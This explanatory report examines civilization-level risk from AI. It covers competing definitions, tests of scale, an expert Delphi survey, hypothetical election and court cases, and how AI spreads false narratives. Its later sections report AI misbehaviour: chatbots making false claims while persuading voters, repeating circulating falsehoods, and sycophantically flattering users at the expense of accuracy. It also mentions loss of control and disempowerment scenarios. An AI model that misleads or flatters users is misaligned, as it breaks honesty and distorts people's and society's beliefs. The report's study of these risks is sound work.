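# Civilization-level risk from AI: what it means, how such harm would be identified, and why incident monitoring misses it

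## What "civilization-level" means

Civilization-level risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI will do lasting damage to the capacities a whole society depends on, such as the ability to form accurate shared beliefs and govern itself through working institutions. Emergency planners, lawyers, computer scientists and political theorists all study very large harms from AI, each using their own terms. Their definitions overlap but differ on how large a harm must be, whether it must be permanent, and whether slow harm counts.

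Two cases show how wide the range is. In March 2024 RAND, an American policy research institute, published a discussion among five of its experts, one of whom, Jeff Alstott, feared the return of smallpox. A lack of technical knowledge, more than a lack of equipment, has historically kept people from making biological weapons, and AI could supply that knowledge to someone who wants to start a pandemic. Such a disaster would have a starting point and, before long, a death toll.

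Benjamin Boudreaux, on the same panel, worried about "a slow-moving catastrophe", in which incremental harms worsen over time and weaken institutions and people's control over their own lives. Boudreaux compared it to climate change and thought it could happen without superintelligent machines. For example, suppose that over ten years the AI assistants people consult about health, money and politics leave the average user wrong about one more question in fifty than they would otherwise have been. Few users would notice, and there would be no single event to report. But voters, jurors, doctors and civil servants would all be working from slightly worse beliefs, and if a handful of models wrote most of the answers, many of the errors would be biased in the same direction.

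### Some basic terms

Harm here means a setback to somebody's interests, whether or not anyone did wrong. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, an article on AI and European law, follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in counting only wrongful setbacks. That condition makes sense in court but fits poorly with slow harms, which can build up while every company and every user behaves lawfully. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as the European Union's AI Act defines it (European Commission, *Article 3*).

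A language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict which words come next, and can therefore write text and answer questions. An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, that lets people talk to a language model or give it tasks. An interaction stream is all the exchanges between an AI system and its users over time. In the imaginary decade above, almost any single conversation would look harmless, and the drift towards error would be visible only across the whole stream.

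### Definitions made for disasters

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law in December 2022, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events or incidents serious enough to significantly damage civilization worldwide or set it back (US Code, GovInfo). The Secretary of Homeland Security must report to Congress on such risks every ten years.

This wording suits smallpox, but it fits a decade of worsening beliefs badly because nobody could name the event. The act's example threats also lean toward identifiable events. They include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies, but cover the climate only in the form of "sudden and severe changes". A lawyer could argue for a wider reading, since the act describes threats by their consequences and allows that a "catastrophic incident" may have a sustained national impact over a prolonged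 period. But that impact would still have to follow from an incident.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), the first assessment under the act, interpreted the act broadly. It included the possibility that AI might destabilize social, economic and governance systems, or end in human disempowerment, a state in which people no longer control their own future. It called the likelihood "deeply uncertain" and found little empirical evidence on either likelihood or consequences. By contrast, it estimated that a supervolcano erupts roughly once every 15,000 years. Risk depends on both likelihood and severity, and researchers can describe how AI might cause harm and how bad that harm could be, but they have very little firm evidence of how probable it is.

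Outside the statute, writers use "catastrophic" more loosely. Baum and Barrett (2018) describe global catastrophic risk, in general terms, as the risk of significant harm to global human civilization. A slow decline could fit that description. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as two separate catastrophic risks.

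The US act defines existential risk narrowly, as human extinction only. Many researchers also include outcomes in which people survive but humanity permanently loses most of its future potential. The definition affected the answers when the moderator of the RAND panel asked whether AI poses an existential risk. Two panelists said yes, two said no, and one was unsure. Boudreaux said yes because people could live on without meaningful activity or connection to one another, which would be an unrecoverable loss. Jonathan Welburn said no, even though Welburn's own worst case was "total system collapse", with wealth and decision-making in the hands of those who own the technology. That might do harm for generations, but Welburn thought humanity would recover. Edward Geist, a nuclear strategist, pointed out that even the hydrogen bomb might not count as an existential risk if the test is extinction,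 because today's arsenals probably could not kill everyone.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the broad meaning more exact by naming three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment. A civilization-scale catastrophe is not existential if humans survive, keep or can restore enough capacity for a viable future, and keep or can regain a real say in it. They allow that disempowerment could come about through gradual delegation and dependence, without an initial acute disaster, but it becomes existential only when no realistic way back remains. People living through a decline would find this very hard to check, since the loss of the last way back may be visible only afterwards.

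### Definitions that admit slow harm

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it usually means the collapse of a whole financial system through interconnected failures. The EU's AI Act defines it differently. Under Article 3(65), as the European Commission's text stood in May 2026, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the line of companies that build products on a model.

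None of this requires an event, so the imaginary decade could qualify, but only if the most capable models caused it. The same drift from older and cheaper models would seem not to qualify. The size threshold is also low for civilization-level harm. Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the act, mentions a chain reaction that affects up to an entire city or community.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) shows how academics use the EU's term "systemic risk". It reviews 86 papers, selected from an initial 1,781, and sorts the risks they describe into 13 categories, including loss of control, warfare, democracy, the economy and information. It concludes that systemic risks tend to be cumulative and rarely have a single source. The review doesn't judge whether any of these risks are plausible, so it is good evidence of usage but doesn't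 support any particular forecast.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) defines societal-scale harm without the legal qualifications, as harm that occurs on the scale of an entire society. It includes harms to individuals and groups when they are "sufficiently widespread", but gives no threshold. It classifies harms by accountability. Some have no responsible group behind them, some go beyond what the makers of an AI system foresaw, some are foreseen and tolerated by the makers, and some are inflicted deliberately by criminals or states. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that this classification has no separate category for extinction.

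Speed makes no difference in this scheme, and the examples run from minutes to years. In the flash crash of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars from the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. For slow harm, Critch and Russell offer an analogy with lead in food. Nobody can perceive the lead in a single meal, but small amounts accumulate and damage mental health. When that happens to enough people, the institutions that rely on them can also break down.

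Smuha distinguishes societal harm from individual and collective harm. If the police use a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour, a person treated unfairly because of it suffers individual harm. All the people treated this way suffer collective harm, which is the sum of their individual harms. But everyone in the country, including people whose faces the system never scans, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Damage to that interest is societal harm, which goes beyond the sum of the individual harms. Likewise, voters have an interest in honest elections even if no one has tried to manipulate them personally, and people who never go to court have an interest in the rule of law.

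According to Smuha, societal harm typically builds up through a widespread or recurring practice, though a single occurrence would do little. It also tends to appear well after people begin using the AI system, which makes the harm and its cause harder to identify. Courts are poorly placed to deal with such harm because the person affected may not know that anything happened, may find the loss too small to sue over, or may have agreed to the practice in return for some convenience. Smuha calls these the knowledge gap, threshold and egocentrism problems.

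Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, has since reached a similar view through trade policy. Its *Collective Societal Risks* (2026) concerns risks that arise as people use AI products and that build up through repetition and scale. The agency argues that EU rules concentrate on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and so overlook the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

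"Sociopolitical risk" is the newest of the competing terms and the closest fit for a slow decline in shared belief. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, defines sociopolitical risks as risks to collective self-determination, meaning a society's capacity to form shared judgments about common problems and act on them through accountable institutions. The social half of this capacity requires that citizens can form, dispute and revise beliefs without systematic distortion, and the political half requires that institutions can register what citizens want, turn it into decisions and answer for the results. Damage to either half, or to the link between them, counts under this definition.

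One example is a government agency that invites public comments on a proposed rule. Suppose the agency verifies that every comment comes from a real person. If nearly everyone now writes with an AI assistant, officials can no longer judge how much people know and care from signs such as a well-built argument or the volume of comments. The agency then misreads the public even though no comment is fraudulent. The definition leaves out provision for people's physical needs, so a smallpox epidemic that spared the courts and the legislature would not obviously be a sociopolitical risk, however many people it killed.

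### A working definition

The term "civilization-level" has no generally accepted definition. In this report, civilization-level harm means lasting damage, across one or more whole societies, to their ability to know things, make decisions, provide for themselves and correct mistakes. Civilization-level risk is the possibility of such harm, judged by both its probability and severity.

Knowing and deciding roughly match the two parts of collective self-determination that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe. Providing means supplying food, power, health care and the other basic needs that the US act covers. Societies correct mistakes through elections, appeals, audits and scientific criticism. This capacity is listed separately because a society that still has it can repair the others.

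| Term | What suffers the harm | Must it last? | Smallest scale that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophic risk (US act) | Human civilization | Not stated | The world |
| Existential risk (US act) | Human survival | Permanent by nature | All of humanity |
| Existential risk (broad sense, as in Sienicki and Sienicki) | Humanity's survival or long-term potential | Yes, permanently | All of humanity |
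| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | The EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | No | Unclear; one example is a city |
| Societal-scale harm (Critch and Russell) | A society, or very many individuals | No | Not fixed |
| Sociopolitical risk (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | Shared judgment and accountable institutions | Not stated | One society |
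| Civilization-level harm (working definition) | Capacities to know, decide, provide and correct | Yes, but not permanently | One whole society |

Under the working definition, a change to a whole society counts as civilization-level harm only if it makes a capacity worse than it would otherwise have been, and the capacity stays worse. Without this requirement, the definition would be too broad, because someone could describe television or the motor car as civilization-level harm simply for having permanently changed whole societies. Anyone who alleges such harm therefore has to establish a baseline, meaning the level of the capacity before AI or without it. "Lasting" and "whole" are still matters of degree, and need tests before anyone can apply them to a real case.

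The definition also separates civilization-level harm from harm to many individuals. Suppose fraudsters use cloned voices to steal $100 from each of ten million people, a billion dollars in total. Critch and Russell might well call this societal-scale harm, and Smuha would call it collective harm, a large sum of private losses. It does not meet the working definition if banks, courts and telephones keep working much as before. It would qualify if people stopped believing anything they heard by telephone, including warnings from hospitals and the police, and nothing replaced the telephone. The agency that misreads its public comments is the reverse case, because a shared capacity is damaged but hardly any individual could point to an injury. Counting victims will therefore overstate some harms of this kind and miss others.

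Extinction is the most extreme civilization-level harm, since it would destroy every capacity a society has, but most civilization-level harm would be much less severe. The flash crash was not civilization-level, because people reversed it within the day. Welburn's worst case, a loss of democratic control that lasts for generations and then ends, would qualify, although Welburn was right that it is not existential in either sense of the word.

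## Tests for deciding whether a harm is on this scale

Five questions make the working definition usable on real cases:

1. How many people and institutions does the harm affect?
2. Which capacity does it damage: knowing, deciding, providing or correcting mistakes?
3. How much worse does that capacity get?
4. Can the society repair the damage, and how fast?
5. How much of the damage did AI cause?

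Most of these questions cover dimensions that earlier researchers used to describe AI harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists severity, scope, reversibility and timeframe among them. The question about capacities comes from the working definition. A strong answer to one question cannot make up for a weak answer to another, so a harm that reached a billion people but faded within a week would not count.

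The question about AI's share is a separate test of whether a harm can be attributed to AI at all. If a parliament stopped paying its judges and the courts closed for years, the country would suffer civilization-level harm that had nothing to do with AI.

### Why each question matters and how it can mislead

Reach matters because the definition requires damage to at least one whole society, but a head count is only a rough guide. More people are usually exposed to a harm than are directly injured by it. If an assistant gives ten million people a wrong answer, for example, many of them may ignore it. A harm can also extend beyond the people who use the system. If faulty software led the few hundred officials who certify a national election to reject valid results, every voter would lose something. The question therefore covers institutions as well as people.

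Naming the damaged capacity keeps investigators from mistaking a large total of private losses, such as the voice-cloning fraud in the previous section, for damage to society. It also helps them decide what to measure, such as waiting times for courts. This is harder when damage spreads from one capacity to another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* gives the example of AI causing mass unemployment, which then causes political instability. Someone who looked only at lost incomes would classify this as harm to provision and miss the harm to government.

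Almost any popular product slightly changes how a society learns or decides, so the test must consider the size of the change. Size is hard to judge early on because effects are often out of proportion to their causes. A court that can hear 1,000 cases a month can keep up with 990 new ones, but if 1,010 arrive each month, its backlog keeps growing.

Whether damage outlives the society's normal means of repair is a better test of whether it is "lasting" than a fixed number of years, because no single number suits every capacity. For a false story about an election, the means of repair include press coverage, official corrections and the next election. For courts, they include new judges and bigger budgets. The test is harder to apply when a society could repair the damage but doesn't. For example, a legislature can hire judges at any time but may put it off for twenty years. Recurring harm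 is also difficult to judge, because each episode may pass quickly, yet the next may arrive before anyone has recovered.

Estimating AI's share of the damage means comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI, which is often different from what happened before it. For example, trust in a country's elections may have been falling for decades before chatbots appeared, in which case it would probably have fallen somewhat further without them. Uncertainty about AI's share is also easy to mistake for evidence that there is no harm, but people can know that their courts are failing long before they know why.

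### A panel of 272 experts

Assessing risk also requires estimating how probable a harm is, which these questions don't cover. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked experts to estimate both probability and severity. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, the organizers share the spread of answers and the reasons for them, and participants can revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with the majority or a well-known expert. Sharing reasons can also reveal when experts disagree only because they understand a term differently.

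The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. They considered 24 risks from an MIT catalogue that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Each expert rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about. For example, 71 claimed expertise in false information, 80 in the concentration of power and 112 in the loss of shared reality.

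For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, by how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. The scale covered ten types of harm, four of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content | Democratic norms |
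|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Moderately offensive content at most | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Hate speech or false stories that affect thousands | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment, incitement to violence | Systematic voter suppression |
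| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide disinformation, mass radicalization | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Breakdown of society, or of truth and trust worldwide | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

Under business as usual, the experts on false or misleading information gave it an average 12.8% chance of causing catastrophic harm by September 2030. The estimates were 18.0% for power centralization, in which AI concentrates power and wealth in a few hands, and about 14% for governance failure, in which laws and oversight do not keep pace with AI. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people. With pragmatic mitigations, the estimate for power centralization fell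 to 11%, and those for false information, governance failure and loss of shared reality were between 5% and 10%.

Saeri and colleagues also calculated an average severity for each risk by multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for the five levels scores 2.55. False information scored 3.44, the fifth highest of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities scored only slightly higher, at 3.49, despite having a much higher chance of catastrophe. Experts evidently thought harm from false information was more likely to fall in the middle of the scale.

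For civilization-level risk, the chance of reaching the top levels of harm is more informative than the average score, because very different risks can have the same average. A risk that is certain to do substantial harm has an average score of 3, and so does a risk with even odds of negligible and catastrophic harm.

The ranking changed when all 272 experts could each choose up to three risks that concerned them most, whether or not they had expertise in them. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and large-scale disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Loss of shared reality, which was outside the top five for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. The gap was wider for overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside people's own field may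 come to mind more easily, or that experts care about things the severity scale does not fully capture.

### What expert judgment can establish

The study is good evidence of what people who work on AI risk believe and why, but much weaker evidence of how often catastrophes will happen. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to check the estimates against, and Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

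The figures may be too high. Specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its risks. Of the 826 experts invited by email or on a colleague's recommendation, 163 completed the survey. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures for catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%. But the definitions of catastrophe differ, and one tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths, so the gap does not measure how far the two groups disagree.

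Small differences between risks deserve little weight. The 95% confidence intervals for false information (8.9% to 18.1%) and power centralization (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap. They also reflect only the variation among the experts, so they would not reveal a mistaken assumption shared by the whole panel. A Delphi study does not rule out such a mistake, because people who read one another's reasons can also converge on an error. On severity, this panel disagreed most about how much probability to give to catastrophic outcomes, which matters most here.

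Adding the probabilities together would also be wrong. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers explained that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. A disaster that began with false information and ended in an authoritarian takeover could count towards several risks.

Finally, five years is a short time for slow harm. An assistant that made people's beliefs slightly worse every year might do little harm by 2030 but a great deal by 2045, which the panel's estimates don't cover.

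### Deaths, money and trust on one scale

The top level of the scale groups a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion and a global breakdown of truth and trust. Taken literally, the first two figures imply a value of $100,000 per life. Two levels down, the scale groups up to 99 casualties with losses of up to $100 million, which implies about $1 million per casualty. The exchange rate between lives and money therefore differs tenfold between the two levels, and the scale gives no rate for trust.

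Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They ask how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression, and they concede that authoritarian lock-in might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They needed a common scale to compare 24 very different risks, so they adapted the best one they could find and tested it with six experts before using it. The practical case for a common scale is that a government with a limited budget has to choose between preparing for epidemics and protecting elections. If it refuses to compare them openly, it will still compare them through its spending.

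"Catastrophic" can mean very different things on this scale. The instructions to experts, published by MIT FutureTech, were to use the highest level when a risk could do several types of harm, so a risk counts as catastrophic if it reaches the top of any one of the ten columns. The 12.8% for false information covers all ten, and the top of the financial column may be the easiest to reach. One expert who rated this risk pointed to scams, the cost of misinformation during COVID-19 and tariffs set off by a viral post, and doubted that anyone could keep the total below $100 billion (about $12 per person worldwide) over five years. Someone who reasons this way could give a high probability of catastrophe without expecting truth and trust to break down anywhere.

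Elsewhere, the scale is stricter than the working definition. On the scale, an authoritarian takeover of one country is severe but not catastrophic, unless it counts as lock-in. Under the working definition, a lasting takeover that destroyed a country's ability to govern itself would qualify, because harm to one whole society is enough. The scale's columns are also inconsistent with one another, because the toxic content column places the breakdown of a society at the top level.

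The scale also barely accounts for recovery. The environmental damage column distinguishes reversible from irreversible harm, but most of the others measure only size. Two losses of $100 billion would get the same rating even if one economy recovered within months and the other never did.

The survey question also didn't specify how much of a harm to attribute to AI. One expert asked whether the panel should rate harm in absolute terms or compared with a world without AI, and gave an example from medicine. Some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain groups of patients look healthier than they are, so those patients are less likely to receive a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The obvious alternative is a more accurate blood test, but many of these patients might never get it because their insurance wouldn't pay. The formula is responsible for all the extra deaths or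 only some of them, depending on the comparison. Another expert thought AI could add only a limited amount of harm through misinformation, because many people already know little about public affairs and believe false things they see on television. Experts who agreed on the facts could therefore give different ratings because they made different comparisons.

Answering the five questions separately shows whether a harm is large because many people died, because an institution failed or because the damage will last. Separate answers don't give the single ranking that a budget office might want, but they are better for deciding whether a harm is civilization-level. That decision depends on which capacity is damaged and for how long, and a single number shows neither.

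### Three cases

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, an estimated 25,000 voters received robocalls in an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice. The voice urged them to "save their vote" for November, and a faked caller ID made the calls appear to come from a local political figure. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the case to argue that AI has made such deception much cheaper, while responding to it remains expensive.

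The calls reached part of one state's electorate. They threatened the capacity to decide and, to a lesser extent, the capacity to know. The 25,000 figure is the number of people exposed, and far fewer could have stayed home because of the calls. Anyone who did permanently lost their vote in that primary but could still vote in November. AI contributed substantially because the imitated voice made the message convincing, although faked caller ID is an older technique and a human impressionist could have recorded something similar.

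The New Hampshire calls did not cause civilization-level harm. On the Delphi scale they would probably count as election interference, which is level 2, or "minor". Proof that all 25,000 people stayed at home would make the offence much more serious, but the harm would still be below civilization level because it would affect only one contest in one state. It would reach that level if calls like these became so common that voters across the country stopped believing genuine messages from election officials, and still did not believe them several elections later. Nobody could establish that by investigating the New Hampshire calls alone.

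In a hypothetical country with 40 million voters, half use the same AI assistant. For six years, it falsely tells the eight million people who ask that officials count postal votes only when the result is close.

The harm reaches the whole country, and it first damages people's ability to know what is true. How serious that damage is depends on what people do with the answer. If one in twenty of those who asked decided not to send in a postal vote, 400,000 people, or 1% of the electorate, would not vote. That would be a grave failure and could change the winner of a close election, but the country would still choose its government through working elections. If a third of voters came to believe that the count was a sham and refused to accept any result, the damage would be on a much larger scale.

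The company could correct the assistant in a day, but repairing the harm would take longer because the correction would reach only people who asked again or heard about it elsewhere. Some voters would have believed the same thing without the assistant, perhaps because a neighbour told them, so an estimate of AI's share of the harm should count them in the baseline.

As described, this case does not yet qualify, because six years of wrong answers to eight million people show exposure but not damage to a capacity. The description does not include what voters believed and did some years after the company corrected the error. The case would qualify if a large part of the electorate still rejected valid results and would have accepted them had the assistant never made the mistake, but not if the false belief faded within a year or two.

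**A permanent backlog in the courts.** In a second hypothetical country, the courts receive a million cases a year and have enough staff to close 1.2 million. Then people begin to use AI to write legal claims, which raises the number of new cases to 1.2 million a year, and the government cuts the courts' budget, so they can close only a million. The backlog grows by 200,000 cases a year. After ten years it has reached two million, and a new case waits about two years before anyone deals with it. Successive governments promise reform, but the backlog never shrinks.

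The harm reaches the whole country, because landlords, employers and officials behave better when they know that someone could sue them. It mainly damages the country's ability to correct mistakes. A two-year wait can lead many people to abandon good claims and keep an innocent person in jail until trial. The normal means of repair have failed for a decade, so the damage is lasting. This is civilization-level harm, even though it may have killed nobody and the Delphi scale, which has no column for courts, would probably not place it at the top.

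AI's share of the backlog is harder to determine. Without the budget cut, the courts would have closed all 1.2 million cases they received. Without the AI-written claims, they would have received only a million cases and closed them all, even with the cut. Removing either change would have prevented the backlog, so in that sense each is responsible for all of it. Attributing half to AI would be a convention for dividing blame rather than a measurement.

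To decide whether AI caused the backlog, we need to know how many cases would have arrived without it. If the number would have stayed at a million, AI was a necessary cause and the backlog is civilization-level harm from AI, although the government shares responsibility for it. If new cases would have risen to 1.2 million anyway, perhaps because of a recession, AI is not the reason for the backlog.

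## False narratives: how AI could spread or harden mistaken beliefs

A false narrative is a mistaken account of events or facts that many people believe, such as the claim that officials ignore postal votes. AI could help create one in four ways. It makes false content easy to produce in bulk. It can argue for a falsehood in conversation and answer each objection. A popular assistant can give millions of people the same wrong or slanted answer. And an assistant that tends to agree with its users can confirm whatever each of them already believes. Propagandists can use the first two deliberately, but the last two can happen without anyone intending to mislead.

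### Cheap content and costly checking

With AI, one person can write hundreds of versions of a false story in an afternoon. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call the result an epistemic flood, in which plausible content is far easier to make than to verify. To rebut the story, fact-checkers have to find the versions, trace their origin, write a correction and get it to the people who saw the story. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, calling for surrender. The forgery was crude and quickly debunked, but the government still had to spend time refuting it in the chaotic early days of the Russian invasion.

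That video came before today's general-purpose AI tools, which make such work easier. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that at least one pro-Kremlin site was publishing more articles because propagandists now use AI to write them.

Few people may read most of these articles, but an assistant that searches the web can repeat their claims to people who would never have visited the sites. The Decoder, a news site about AI, described how Russian networks target chatbots. An operation known as Storm-1516 claimed that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

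### Persuasion in conversation

Hause Lin and colleagues ran the best-known election experiments, which *Nature* published in December 2025. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of traditional adverts in the previous two elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump.

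*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained a month later. It also reports much larger, double-digit shifts when chatbots argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Many voters presumably had weaker opinions about the measure than about Trump.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study published in *Science*, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month after talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, people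 still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

Models were most persuasive when they offered facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to supply plenty of information moved opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear gain from either tailoring or interaction. The interaction result conflicts with the *Science* study, but that study's direct comparison of conversations with written messages deserves more weight because the study is so large.

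The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to supply information. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. A model apparently gets more claims wrong when it fits more of them into a conversation.

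In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied.

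The researchers went back to 2,782 participants five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. A single conversation with AI therefore had a small lasting effect. Whether the effects of many conversations would add up is a separate question that is hard to test. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) studied short doses of partisan news and concluded that an experiment able to detect accumulation would need an unrealistically large number of participants.

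### The same error, repeated to millions

An assistant can mislead people by answering their questions about the news incorrectly, even when it isn't arguing for anything. Several organizations have measured how often such errors occur.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asks chatbots about false claims already circulating. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explained that AI companies had made their chatbots decline fewer questions and given them access to the web. Both changes made the chatbots more useful but gave them more opportunities to repeat falsehoods. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that the rate for 11 chatbots was still above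 28% in January 2026.

NewsGuard chooses claims that are likely to mislead chatbots, so these rates don't mean that a third of ordinary answers are false. The January test also used only ten claims, so a single claim that fooled every chatbot could add ten percentage points to the overall rate. Results have since looked better in at least one test. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked popular chatbots and search engines 30 questions based on recent false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots did well, although some of the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse.

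For more ordinary questions about the news, the best evidence comes from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. EBU (2025) found major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, in 20% of assistants' answers. The often-quoted figure of 45%, which appears in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, covers answers with significant problems of any kind, including poor sourcing. Broadcasters have a stake in the result because they compete with assistants for audiences, but they also reported that, on the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% within a year.

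The two audits measure different things, and an assistant that rarely repeats false claims can still source its answers poorly. Google's Gemini did worst in the broadcasters' study, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing. But it was one of the two best assistants in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, repeating only about 17% of the false claims.

None of these audits measured what people believed afterwards, so at most they allow a rough estimate of how many people were exposed to errors. EBU cites a survey in which 7% of people who read news online used AI assistants for it. In a country with 40 million online news readers, that would be 2.8 million people. If each asked one question a week and a fifth of the answers had major errors, they would receive 560,000 faulty answers a week. Friends or newspapers would correct many of these errors if they were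 all different, but if they were all the same, more than half a million people could come to share a false belief.

Mistakes are more dangerous to a society when people share them than when they make an equal number of different ones. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose 1,001 voters face a yes-or-no question, and each has a 55% chance of being right. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 99.9% of the time. Now suppose they all ask one assistant that is right 80% of the time, and adopt its answer. Each voter is now more likely to be right, but the majority is right only 80% of the time, because when the assistant is wrong, everyone is wrong.

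Real voters have never formed their views independently, since they watch the same news. But a newspaper's mistakes are public, and its rivals can point them out. An AI assistant answers people in private, on work, health, shopping and politics, so nobody may notice when millions of people get the same bad answer.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the term belief homogenization for a subtler version of this problem, in which reliance on a few similar models narrows the range of ideas in public debate. Companies train models to give answers that people rate as helpful and safe, which tends to favour uncontroversial ones. The researchers worry about the effect on framing, meaning which questions people ask and which solutions they consider, though they don't expect AI to convert whole populations to one ideology. If most people who ask why rents are high get the same three causes in the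 same order, a fourth cause may drop out of the discussion even if every answer is accurate.

In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote with the help of a language model that favoured one side of an issue. The opinions they stated afterwards moved towards the side the model favoured. They had come to write, whereas participants in the persuasion experiments had come to debate. The experiment is old for this field, but it is still relevant because hundreds of millions of people now use assistants for writing.

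Competition may limit homogenization, because scientists and other demanding users want new ideas and will pay for models that supply them. That pressure is weaker for government letters, legal documents and everyday questions, where people often prefer a safe, standard answer. Agreement is also often good. If assistants lead more people to the correct answer about how a vaccine works, their beliefs become more alike and society is better informed.

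### An assistant that agrees with everyone

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. It arises partly because companies train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did.

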